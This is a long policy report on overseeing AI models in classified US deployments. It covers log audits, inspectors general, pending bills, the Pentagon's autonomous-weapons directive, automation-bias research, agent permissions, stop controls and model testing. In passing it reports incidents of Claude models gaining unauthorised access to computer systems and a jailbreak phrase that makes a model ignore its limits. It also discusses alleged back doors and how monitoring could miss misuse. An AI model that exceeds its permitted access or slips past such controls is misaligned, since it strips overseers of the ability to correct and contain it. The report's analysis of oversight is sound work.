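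The monitor has to connect requests from different users over weeks or months. A developer's classifier is poorly suited to this when an agency uses several suppliers. If the analysts identify the phones with ChatGPT, trace associations with Gemini and write the files with an open-weight model, OpenAI and Google each handle one harmless-looking step, and nobody monitors the third on a developer's behalf. Only the agency, or a host that runs all three models, could connect the steps.

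The combined record would itself be dangerous because it would show whom the agency was investigating, who was investigating them and what they had found. A foreign spy would want it more than most of the model's answers. It should stay inside the enclave, and the agency should also log the auditors' searches.

American surveillance law has a precedent for audits of this kind. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government collects the communications of foreigners abroad, and FBI staff can search some of them for information about Americans. Justice Department lawyers audit those searches. In an April 2022 opinion, which the government published with redactions a year later, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described a search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst's stated reason was that the campaign might be a target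 of foreign influence. The auditors concluded that only eight of the search terms were connected closely enough to foreign influence to justify their use.

The analyst's reason gave the auditors a claim to test, though it did not prove that the search was proper. They could test it because they had security clearances, worked outside the analyst's unit and could see the whole batch. An agency could audit a model's log in the same way if it recorded the reason for each request and kept related requests together.

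### Developer staff and inspectors

Cleared staff from the developer, like those OpenAI plans to involve, can do some of this work. An engineer who notices thousands of similar lookups can ask the unit about them. But the engineer's report can vouch only for what the unit let them see. The engineer also depends on the government for clearance and access, and works for a company that wants its contract renewed.

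The contract could allow developer staff to report a suspected breach directly to the agency's inspector general, who is cleared to hear it. Without that term, an engineer who finds a breach might have to choose between staying silent and breaking secrecy law.

Congress has considered protecting people in this position. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from May 2025, would prohibit retaliation against employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report security vulnerabilities or violations of federal law on AI. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported in November that the bill was still pending, although its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, had tried to speed it through the Senate in September. The bill might not protect an engineer who reported a lawful use that broke the developer's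 contract.

Other proposals would help people on the government's side report problems. Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act would create confidential and anonymous channels for reporting misuse of military AI, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. It would also make the Pentagon keep records of how it selected targets, for review after an attack. A separate proposal, which the law firm Wiley described in *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, would let Pentagon and contractor staff report AI incidents, including a system operating "outside approved guardrails". However, a user could misuse a model while the system worked as approved.

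Of the American overseers listed, an inspector general is best placed to establish why an agency used a model. Inspectors general audit an agency from within and report to both its head and Congress. Their staff can read logs, interview analysts, examine case files and check whether the law allowed the work. They can also compare the agency's practice with the limits in a developer's contract, if they are given it.

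Inspector general audits are slow, and the agency's leaders have some power over them. The defense secretary can stop an audit that involves intelligence or sensitive operational plans, although the inspector general must then inform congressional committees. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others, which may make their successors more cautious.

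In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge from outside the intelligence services, oversees how they use their surveillance powers. The commissioner publishes an annual report and puts the secret parts in a confidential annex. A government could have a similar body inspect its model logs as well.

### Publishing totals

Audits can produce numbers that are safe to release even when the prompts are not. An audit of the network in the example above could show 30 million requests, about 30,500 reviewed alerts and 540 confirmed violations over 30 days. A security officer would check these figures before release, and might round or delay any small number that could reveal a particular operation.

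From these totals alone, a developer could learn that 98% of the alerts were false and improve its classifier without reading any prompts. An agency that uses Claude Gov could likewise send Anthropic a monthly count of high risk scores.

Usage totals are weak evidence of whether an agency is behaving well, because they depend on what the agency counts and how its software works. American intelligence officials publish the number of FBI searches for Americans in the Section 702 data, which fell from about 3 million in one year to about 119,000 in the next. Much of the drop followed a change to the search software that required staff to opt in to searching that data. The totals alone could not show how many of the remaining searches were improper, so someone had to read a sample of them to find out.

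### How Microsoft investigated an Israeli military unit

In 2025 Microsoft had to investigate its customer Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, without reading the unit's files. The case involved Azure, Microsoft's commercial cloud, rather than an isolated copy of a model, but it shows how much a host can learn from its own records.

In May 2025, after protests by employees, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. In August, The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli military's Unit 8200 was using Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Much of the data was stored in the Netherlands. The journalists relied partly on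 leaked Microsoft documents and on sources in Israeli intelligence.

Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, so the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to lead a new review. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, because the company's customer privacy commitments prevented them from accessing the military's content.

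On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's account. The evidence concerned the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled the subscriptions involved, including certain storage and AI services. It kept its other contracts with the ministry and continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel.

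The records could show that the customer was storing an unusual amount of data in a particular country and paying for particular services, but not that the data were phone calls or whose calls they were. The journalists' sources supplied that information, and without them Microsoft might not have known which subscriptions to examine. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's reporting had helped the company.

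Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance programme by cutting off the services, but the recordings still existed. According to The Guardian, the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article.

The same approach would be less effective in a segregated deployment. A cloud company that runs a classified region still has billing and storage records, and its cleared staff could investigate a sudden increase in use. A developer that just supplied the weights might have only an invoice, perhaps from a contractor and for a fixed fee. Behind an air gap, even the usage records could be in the customer's building. Leaks are also less likely when everyone who knows about a programme could lose their clearance and go to prison for talking.

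Contracts could improve auditing at little expense by requiring regular usage totals, broken down by office and type of service. If requests from an office that handles domestic security jumped from 10,000 to 5 million a month, the developer would know to ask an inspector to look there, though the jump alone would not prove misuse.

### What S. 5601 would make companies report

In the United States, the most developed recent proposal for compulsory reporting is S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2026. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), it would apply to companies that have or are seeking Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from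 a company that did. The bill would therefore cover a large contractor that builds Claude or ChatGPT into its own product, as well as the model's developer.

The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the detailed regulations. Companies would have to describe how they vet employees, control access to their models and prevent theft of the weights. They would also report known or suspected espionage, sabotage and unauthorised access. According to Vincent, the reports would also cover cases where a model evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted.

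The main deadlines are:

- 72 hours to notify the Pentagon of anything that presents an acute national security risk, such as stolen weights
- seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model, once the company knows that it is material
- seven days for the secretary to pass an acute-risk notice to the Armed Services committees of both chambers
- at least every 90 days for the company to recertify that its information is accurate and complete.

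Banks is mainly concerned with spies inside AI companies. In an October letter to Pete Hegseth and Russell Vought, he warned that a malicious employee could reveal military applications, steal weights or install a back door, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. S. 5601 addresses those dangers directly and would also help the Pentagon judge whether the copy it receives is safe to install.

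But the reports described so far cover only the company and its model. Suppose a contractor's employee copies the weights of a Pentagon model onto a private drive, and an intelligence unit uses the same model to build files on 100,000 Americans. The company would have 72 hours to report the theft. Neither the company nor the Pentagon would have to report the surveillance, and in a deployment like Claude Gov's, the company probably wouldn't know about it. The company could truthfully recertify its security every 90 days while the surveillance continued.

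Vincent writes that the bill would promote transparency about the military's use of AI. It would do so only indirectly, for example if a report about a model's behaviour happened to describe what the user was doing. The company would also have to learn of the behaviour, and in an enclave the agency or the host would have to tell it.

Gillibrand's earlier bill, S. 4656, would regulate the government's own conduct. The Pentagon would need logs that auditors can use before it deployed AI for purposes such as supporting lethal targeting or analyzing people in the United States, and it would have to keep monitoring these systems afterwards. It would also have to notify the Armed Services committees 15 days before first deploying each category of use or, in extraordinary circumstances, within 48 hours afterwards. The committees would learn of each new category of use, how the Pentagon had tested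 the system and who was responsible, but they would not automatically receive the logs.

Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026. S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and the usual way for such a measure to become law is as part of the annual defence bill. Eastland reported that month in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders had agreed to attach three chip export measures to that bill, whose final text was not yet public. If S. 5601 is not in the final text and does not pass separately, it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. In June a Texas congressman had proposed a weaker measure, voluntary guidance on insider threats for AI contractors, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

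Companies that signed the White House accord on AI also agreed, without a law requiring it, to hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). As with S. 5601, the auditors would examine the developer. An auditor could find that OpenAI's classifiers worked perfectly without knowing what requests the Pentagon had sent through them, unless the Pentagon agreed to share those requests.

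Congress can also ask for information. The Democrats, who won both chambers in November, have promised to investigate AI companies and government surveillance, among many other subjects (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). From January, their committee chairs will be able to subpoena a developer or a host as well as the Pentagon.

President Trump has made such requests harder to answer. On 20 November he ordered all federal contractors and subcontractors to consult his administration about inquiries from Congress and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. Companies that don't comply could lose their contracts and be suspended from future work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). The same week, the White House Counsel told agencies to get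 approval before agreeing to appear before Congress.

The order does not ban companies from answering, and courts can enforce limits on executive privilege. The privilege mainly covers the confidentiality of White House deliberations, so a host's record of how many requests an agency made each month seems to fall outside it. But a company with billions of dollars in government contracts may prefer to wait for a court to confirm this before answering, and by then it may have deleted the logs under its ordinary retention rules. A contract or statute could prevent this by requiring the agency and the host to preserve their logs for several years, and longer once a committee or inspector general has asked for them.

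## Keeping people in charge of what the model's output leads to

An inspector can use logs to see what a model answered, but an officer may have acted on the answer long before anyone reads the logs. So the agency also needs people who can stop a bad answer from doing harm. Officials usually call this "human oversight", which covers four different jobs.

Suppose a military command uses a model to suggest buildings where an enemy might store weapons. A senior official first approves this kind of use. When the model flags a building, an officer checks the evidence before passing the suggestion on. A watch officer supervises the system and suspends it if it suddenly flags ten times as many buildings as usual. After a strike, investigators find out what the building contained.

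| Job | Who does it in an isolated deployment | What it can prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a kind of use beforehand | Senior officials and agency lawyers; the developer, through its contract | A whole class of uses | A wrong answer within an approved use |
| Checking an output before acting on it | The user or a second officer | Action on a wrong answer | Mistakes that a quick look does not reveal |
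| Supervising a running system, with power to stop it | A watch officer or the host's administrators | Further harm once something looks wrong | Mistakes that take effect before anyone notices |
| Reviewing afterwards | Supervisors, inspectors general, sometimes Congress | A repeat of the mistake | The first instance of harm |

The developer can influence the first job when it negotiates the terms of use, but after delivery a company in Anthropic's position cannot do any of the other three. A government can truthfully say that people oversee its AI even if they do only one of the four jobs, so it matters which one an official means.

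### What the armed forces reportedly do with commercial models

Most known uses inform a person's decision without carrying it out. In February 2026 Amodei listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the Pentagon's uses of Claude. Officials also use models for paperwork. Emil Michael estimated that a model could draft a mandatory report to Congress in five hours, compared with 200 for staff (Fortune, 2026). He did not say how much of the five hours goes into checking the draft. Mistakes in such a report matter too, because Congress uses it to oversee the department.

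Accounts of combat use are harder to assess. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites press reports that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but what Claude did is unconfirmed. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* relays a Washington Post report that the Pentagon was still using Claude in late March to support its bombing campaign in Iran. A Bloomberg article from June, which NDTV republished, also mentions Claude's use in Iran operations. Supporting the campaign could mean anything from translating messages to ranking targets.

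In the same article, Bloomberg mentioned a Pentagon investigation into a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg did not report that AI played any part in the strike.

The Congressional Research Service wrote that, as of April, nobody outside the Pentagon was known to have evidence of Claude or any other frontier model running inside an autonomous weapon. Secret programmes could still exist, but the known uses suggest that the main problem for now is how people handle a model's recommendations.

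### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out. The military must design weapons with autonomous functions so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive adds more specific duties:

- The military must test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy that is trying to defeat it.
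- The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for more input.
- Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them.

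Each of the two reviews requires approval from three officials. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both, joined by the research chief in the first and the acquisition chief in the second. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people.

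The directive does not require a person to approve each target. A commander can exercise the required judgment by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own, according to the Congressional Research Service. The directive also never defines "appropriate levels". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances. That flexibility is reasonable for a ship's gun that has seconds to hit an incoming missile, but it also makes a breach very hard to prove, since the Pentagon can argue that almost any amount of judgment was appropriate.

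Debates about these weapons often classify them by the human's place in a "loop". A human is "in the loop" if the weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, "on the loop" if an operator watches and can halt an attack, and "out of the loop" if the weapon needs no operator for either task. The same machine can fit more than one description. Anduril, an American arms maker, advertised its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that a person still made the final decision on each target. A military could remove that step by changing its procedures, without altering the drone.

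It can also be unclear whether a person has selected a target. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. An officer approved an attack on the formation, but the approval may not cover a search for individual tanks thought to have belonged to it. A model that turns old intelligence into a target list could create the same problem, so each approval should have an expiry time and a defined area.

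### Software that recommends targets

For commercial models, the directive's exclusions may matter more than its vague standard. It does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapon systems. If Claude ranks possible targets and an officer enters one into a separate weapon's controls, Claude would ordinarily not count as part of the weapon. The directive's rules for weapons might then never apply to the model, even if the officer accepted every recommendation within seconds.

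CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The directive's testing and approval rules would then apply to the software. But the boundaries of such a system would be hard to define, because a strike also relies on maps, translations and weather forecasts.

The House's draft of the annual defence bill is narrower. It would require the Pentagon to have guidelines for AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This fits a model like Claude better because it covers advice without requiring the model to be classed as a weapon.

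The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft, finished on 10 June, mostly concerns the weapons themselves. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would write much of the directive into law and spell out what judgment requires. Operators would need a way to intervene and a fail-safe that returns the system to manual control. The Pentagon would have to record the data and logic behind each target selection and collect reports of failures and near misses. Neither chamber's provisions had become law by early December.

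### Whether the directive changed in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year. Just Security described the update as still pending in July, and it is unclear whether Hegseth has since issued one. The law requires him to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change and explain it, so members of Congress could know of a revision before the public does.

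Senator Ruben Gallego worried that 90 days was too short to study the risks. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would protect American troops from friendly fire, including friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations. An annual review is sensible for technology that changes this quickly, but it also gives each administration a regular chance to loosen the rules.

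The Pentagon had already revised its doctrine on how the military chooses targets in April, without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carries its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In a chapter about the future, the doctrine describes a move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used above, people would supervise a running system instead of checking each output. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

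A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is consistent with the doctrine, since the official was describing the present and the chapter is about what may happen in the future. But the official did not say which decisions count as critical, or how long the person in the loop spends on each one.

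### The exemption from the rules on high-impact AI

Civilian agencies have more detailed rules under Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, a use of AI is "high-impact" when the output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, keep monitoring it and train its operators. They must also provide suitable human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

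M-25-21 and the office's later memorandum on ideological neutrality both exempt national security systems. An agency using a model to help decide who receives a benefit would have to follow M-25-21's rules, but one using the same model on a military command network to help decide whom to attack would not.

Until June 2026, a separate policy covered the exempt systems: President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, from October 2024. Its accompanying framework banned some uses of AI and set minimum safeguards for high-impact ones. President Trump's June memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, was to write a replacement with the Office of Management and Budget within 90 days, keeping it as consistent with M-25-21 as was "appropriate". It is unclear whether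 they finished it. Trump also ordered a classified annex, so some of the new rules may be secret.

EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties. The criticism is partly fair, since the provisions in Trump's memorandum that forbid unlawful surveillance and hold commanders responsible add little to existing law. The memorandum does require AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor them and correct problems. That definition covers supervision of the system but would not by itself require anyone to check an answer before acting on it.

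For now, the exempt systems are subject to existing law, Trump's memorandum and the Pentagon's own policies. Those policies include a 2021 memo on responsible AI that calls for "real-time monitoring". In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials responsible for ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on four said their project's requirements did not match the memo's principles.

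Some of the projects were at an early stage, most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the memo, and ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample. The staffing shortage is more worrying. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the division that helps teach staff about these principles, but only three were filled as of February 2026, and the auditors thought the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

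### OpenAI's staff "in the loop"

OpenAI lists its cleared staff as a safeguard, along with its classifiers and contract terms. Its engineers are meant to help the government use the models, and safety researchers "in the loop" are meant to help improve the systems over time. The company has not said how many people do this or whether they can stop anything.

When military officials speak of a human in the loop, they mean that nothing happens until that person decides. An approver needs the authority to say no, enough evidence and time to judge, and a procedure that makes everyone else wait for the answer. OpenAI has described its staff as helping and improving, which makes them advisers. An adviser can have all the evidence and still be unable to stop the operation, so the phrase "in the loop" suggests more than OpenAI's description supports.

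It is also hard to see how the company's staff could approve individual attacks. They are outside the chain of command, and the Pentagon objected strongly to calling Anthropic during an operation. A civilian who personally approved strikes could also count as taking a direct part in the fighting, and so lose civilians' protection from attack under the law of war.

Advisers are still useful. An OpenAI researcher who learns that the model confuses two types of vehicle can warn the unit and have the next version trained to tell them apart. This could prevent more mistakes than checking a few answers would. But this work improves the system gradually, so a customer should not count it as a check on the model's current recommendations.

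### How far people defer to a machine

Having a person check an output works only if that person is prepared to disagree with it. People sometimes follow a machine too readily, which psychologists call automation bias, or reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which they call algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested aversion to AI advice and over-reliance on it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a survey experiment with 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could reconsider their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers varied the difficulty of the task and the adviser's stated competence. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

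This raises the concern that short training courses might turn sceptical beginners into overconfident users. The study cannot show that training has this effect, because the researchers measured people's knowledge and did not vary it. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at stake.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments with a more vivid decision. Over 500 participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall which was which and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, most participants changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing. The images were hard to remember, so participants had reason to doubt themselves. Officers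 with a photograph in front of them might resist bad advice better, but they would also expect a system their command had approved to be better than random.

More recent experiments have used language models or larger samples, though not in security decisions. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors advice from a language model on six cases. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. They scored about 73% on diagnosis, compared with about 85% for the others, even though all of them had taken a course on AI and were free to ignore the advice. The sample is small, but the participants were professionals doing familiar work.

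In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) examined how the design of a checking task affected 2,784 participants who reviewed an AI system's suggestions. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. Military software could easily have the same flaw. If officers can accept a recommendation with one click but have to write a paragraph to reject it, tired officers will accept more recommendations. Requiring a short reason for either choice would remove the incentive to accept.

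If a model is right 95% of the time and an officer working alone is right 85% of the time, the officer should usually follow the model. The officer's review helps only if it catches some of the 5% of cases the model gets wrong, which requires evidence the model did not produce, such as the original photograph. Rereading the model's summary would add very little.

### Six hundred recommendations in a shift

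Even careful officers need enough time to check each recommendation. Suppose four officers receive 600 recommendations in an eight-hour shift. If they take no breaks, they have 1,920 minutes in total, or 3.2 minutes per recommendation. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, they can do only 128, about a fifth of the total. The command could truthfully report that an officer had approved every recommendation, even if nobody had properly checked the other 472.

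If 5% of the 600 recommendations are wrong, the shift contains 30 mistakes. If a proper check finds nine in ten mistakes, officers who properly check a random 128 recommendations should find about six. A quick look at all 600 would do better if it caught more than about a fifth of the mistakes. An agency could find out which method is better by planting known errors among the recommendations and timing its officers.

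There are several ways to narrow the gap between recommendations and checks:

| Remedy | Effect in this example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer outputs | Officers can check everything if the system sends at most 128 | The system may withhold something important |
| Random sampling | Officers check 128 and can estimate the error rate for the rest | Most individual mistakes still get through |
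| Ranking by consequence | Officers check the 100 most serious and 28 others | Someone has to rank them correctly |
| More staff | 19 officers can check all 600 | The command needs 15 more qualified people on every shift |

Ranking would help the officers find the mistakes that matter most, though not more mistakes overall, because they still do only 128 checks. If five of the 100 most serious recommendations are wrong, officers who check all 100 should catch four or five of them. A random sample would include only about 21 of the 100, so they would catch about one. The ranking should not come from the model alone, since a model that mistakes a hospital for a warehouse would probably also rank the strike as routine. A simple rule is safer, such as treating anything that could kill someone as serious.

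Sampling is better suited to work that staff can correct later. If officers find errors in six of 128 randomly chosen summaries of foreign news, the error rate across the whole batch is probably between 2% and 10%, and the agency can decide whether that is acceptable. An average error rate gives little assurance about any single attack. A better rule for attacks is that a recommendation expires at the end of the shift if nobody has properly checked it, so that delay never counts as approval.

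Software can also speed up each check by displaying the original photograph and the date of each source. A check might then take 10 minutes, and the same four officers could do 192. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that automated checks might prevent some errors, for instance by comparing a proposed target with public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. This works best when the comparison uses separate data, so it doesn't repeat the model's mistake.

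### When the model acts through tools

All of this assumes that a person decides whether to act on the model's answer. An agent can search databases, send messages or run other programs without waiting for that decision. The Pentagon announced in June that it was building an "interoperable network of AI agents" for commanders, and said human judgment would remain central to every targeting decision. Whether human judgment remains central will depend on which actions the agents can take without a person's approval.

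The agency uses permissions to control what the model's output can lead to. An agent that summarises reports needs to read them, but not to edit them or send orders. These limits should be set in the accounts and networks the agent uses, because the model may fail to follow an instruction in the system prompt. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Behind an air gap, an agent that exceeded its task could not reach the internet, but it might reach everything else on the same classified network.

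For riskier actions, the agency can add an approval point, where the agent pauses until a person agrees. Suppose an agent plans reconnaissance flights:

1. It reads intelligence reports and weather data without asking anyone.
2. It drafts an order for a flight and shows an officer the exact route, time and purpose.
3. The officer approves that order. If the agent changes the route, the approval lapses.
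4. The agent sends the order through an account that can transmit only approved flight orders.

The model should not be able to approve its own request or pass the request to a second agent for approval. The officers also need to see related requests together, since ten flights that are harmless on their own could add up to continuous surveillance of one town. An agency that adds too many approval points will be back to 3.2 minutes per decision, so it should require approval only for actions that are dangerous or hard to undo.

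The Pentagon already does something like this for software. Rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 treat AI-written code as unverified and require a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers stay accountable for the code. A similar rule for operations could specify which actions always need a named officer's approval.

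The agency also needs a control that stops the agent, and in an isolated deployment it has to hold that control itself. Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on. Even if a contractor runs the machines, the agency's watch officer should be able to stop the agent without calling the contractor.

Switching off the model may not fully stop an agent, because orders it has already sent may be waiting in other systems and programs it started may keep running. A complete stop would end the agent's session, revoke its accounts, cancel its waiting orders and list what it had already done. In the reconnaissance example, a drone might be in the air, so the unit also needs a pilot who can take over or a safe default such as returning to base. Staff should rehearse the stop on the real network, including while the model is in the middle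 of a task, because cancelling only half the orders could be more dangerous than letting the agent finish.

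## Testing, updating and withdrawing the model

A watch officer can stop a misbehaving agent in minutes, but the fault may still be in the model. To correct a fault in the weights, the agency has to install a different model, which it should test first. Most public information about how the Pentagon does this comes from court declarations by Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. In the California case, the government's lawyers also relied on Ramasamy's description of the Pentagon's own testing.

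### From delivery to approval

The cloud provider and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before the Pentagon approves it for operational use. The testing includes a comparison with a baseline, a record of how a model normally performs.

| Step | Who does the work | What Anthropic learns |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Anthropic | Which model it has supplied |
| Testing | Cloud provider and Pentagon | Only what the Pentagon puts in its feedback and requests |
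| Approval | Pentagon | The decision, if someone passes it on |
| Operation | Users and host | Nothing about prompts or risk scores, unless someone reports a problem |
| Replacement | Anthropic trains a new model; cloud provider and Pentagon test it | Which faults the Pentagon chose to report |

Testers can miss new failures if they compare a model with a baseline only by total score. Suppose an agency has 500 test prompts. Its current model answers 440 of them acceptably and the new one answers 455. The new model may have fixed 35 of the old model's failures and introduced 20 of its own. If those 20 all concern one country's radar systems, the analysts who watch that country will be worse off. Testers therefore need to compare the models prompt by prompt. They should also count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a user notices a refusal at once but may act on a wrong answer.

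An agency that keeps good logs can also run last month's real requests through the new model and compare its answers with the old model's. It can do this inside the enclave without declassifying anything. The developer cannot run this test because it has never seen the requests.

### Why a repair means a new model

Anthropic has to replace a faulty model entirely because a language model's behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, and developers can rarely remove one fault safely by editing a small set of them. Some developers can deliver a change as a small add-on file that adjusts the weights, but the add-on could affect any answer, so the agency would still have to repeat its tests.

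A model's answers can vary even when its weights stay fixed. Models usually generate text partly at random, so an analyst who asks the same question twice may get two different replies. Answers also change when the host edits the system prompt, connects a new database or gives the model another tool. The agency should test these changes too, since its testers approved the model in only one setup.

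### Getting a repair into the enclave

Suppose users of the public service discover a phrase that makes Claude ignore its limits when it acts as an agent. Anthropic can start blocking the phrase there without waiting for a new model. A repair inside the enclave would take more steps:

1. Anthropic tries the phrase on its own copy of Claude Gov, which may react differently from the commercial model.
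2. If the phrase works, Anthropic warns the contractor or the Pentagon, whose staff try it inside the enclave.
3. The agency limits the danger with the controls it has. It can add a filter, take away a tool or go back to an earlier model.
4. Anthropic trains a replacement, and the cloud provider and the Pentagon test it.

After sending the warning, Anthropic doesn't know which units are in danger or whether anyone has acted. A contract could require the agency to confirm within a few days that it has received the warning and dealt with it.

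Faults that analysts find inside the enclave are harder to report, because the prompt may be secret. Staff can try to write an unclassified prompt that causes the same failure. For example, if the model confuses two secret bases, they could describe two invented towns with the same features. If the model handles the invented towns correctly, the developer can study the fault only if it has staff with the right clearance.

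OpenAI plans to update its own classifiers on the Pentagon's classified network. This could let it fix some faults faster, because a classifier can block a dangerous answer without any change to the model. But a bad update could suddenly block legitimate work, so the Pentagon would want to test each update first, which would use up some of the time saved.

### Back doors, drift and the kill switch

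Emil Michael's memorandum of 2 March 2026 was the Pentagon's only written analysis of the risk when it designated Anthropic. It listed three technical dangers: Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, the model could "drift", and it could contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

Within weeks, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic might interfere with a running model. On 17 March, Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. Three days later, Ramasamy replied that Anthropic had "never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working", as quoted in *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). In his next declaration, on 24 March, Michael discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers later wrote that Anthropic's access to a running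 model was not the Pentagon's real concern.

Michael used "drift" to mean that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. This cannot happen to a copy already in the enclave, because Anthropic cannot add data to its weights. Engineers use the word for a real problem with the opposite cause, in which a model becomes less accurate because the world has changed and nobody has given it new data. For example, if an enemy starts using a new missile, a model trained before then may keep mistaking it for an older one. The agency can catch this by repeating its tests every few months with new prompts.

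A back door usually means a secret way into a system. Michael did not explain how one could work in Claude. The Pentagon also told the court about an audit of its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but its lawyers never claimed that the audit had found any.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access or control deployed models "unrebutted", meaning that the government offered nothing to contradict it. This is weaker support than an independent inspection of the systems would provide. Still, the Pentagon and its hosts run the machines and had strong reason to produce evidence of a hidden connection if there was one.

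### What testing could miss in the next model

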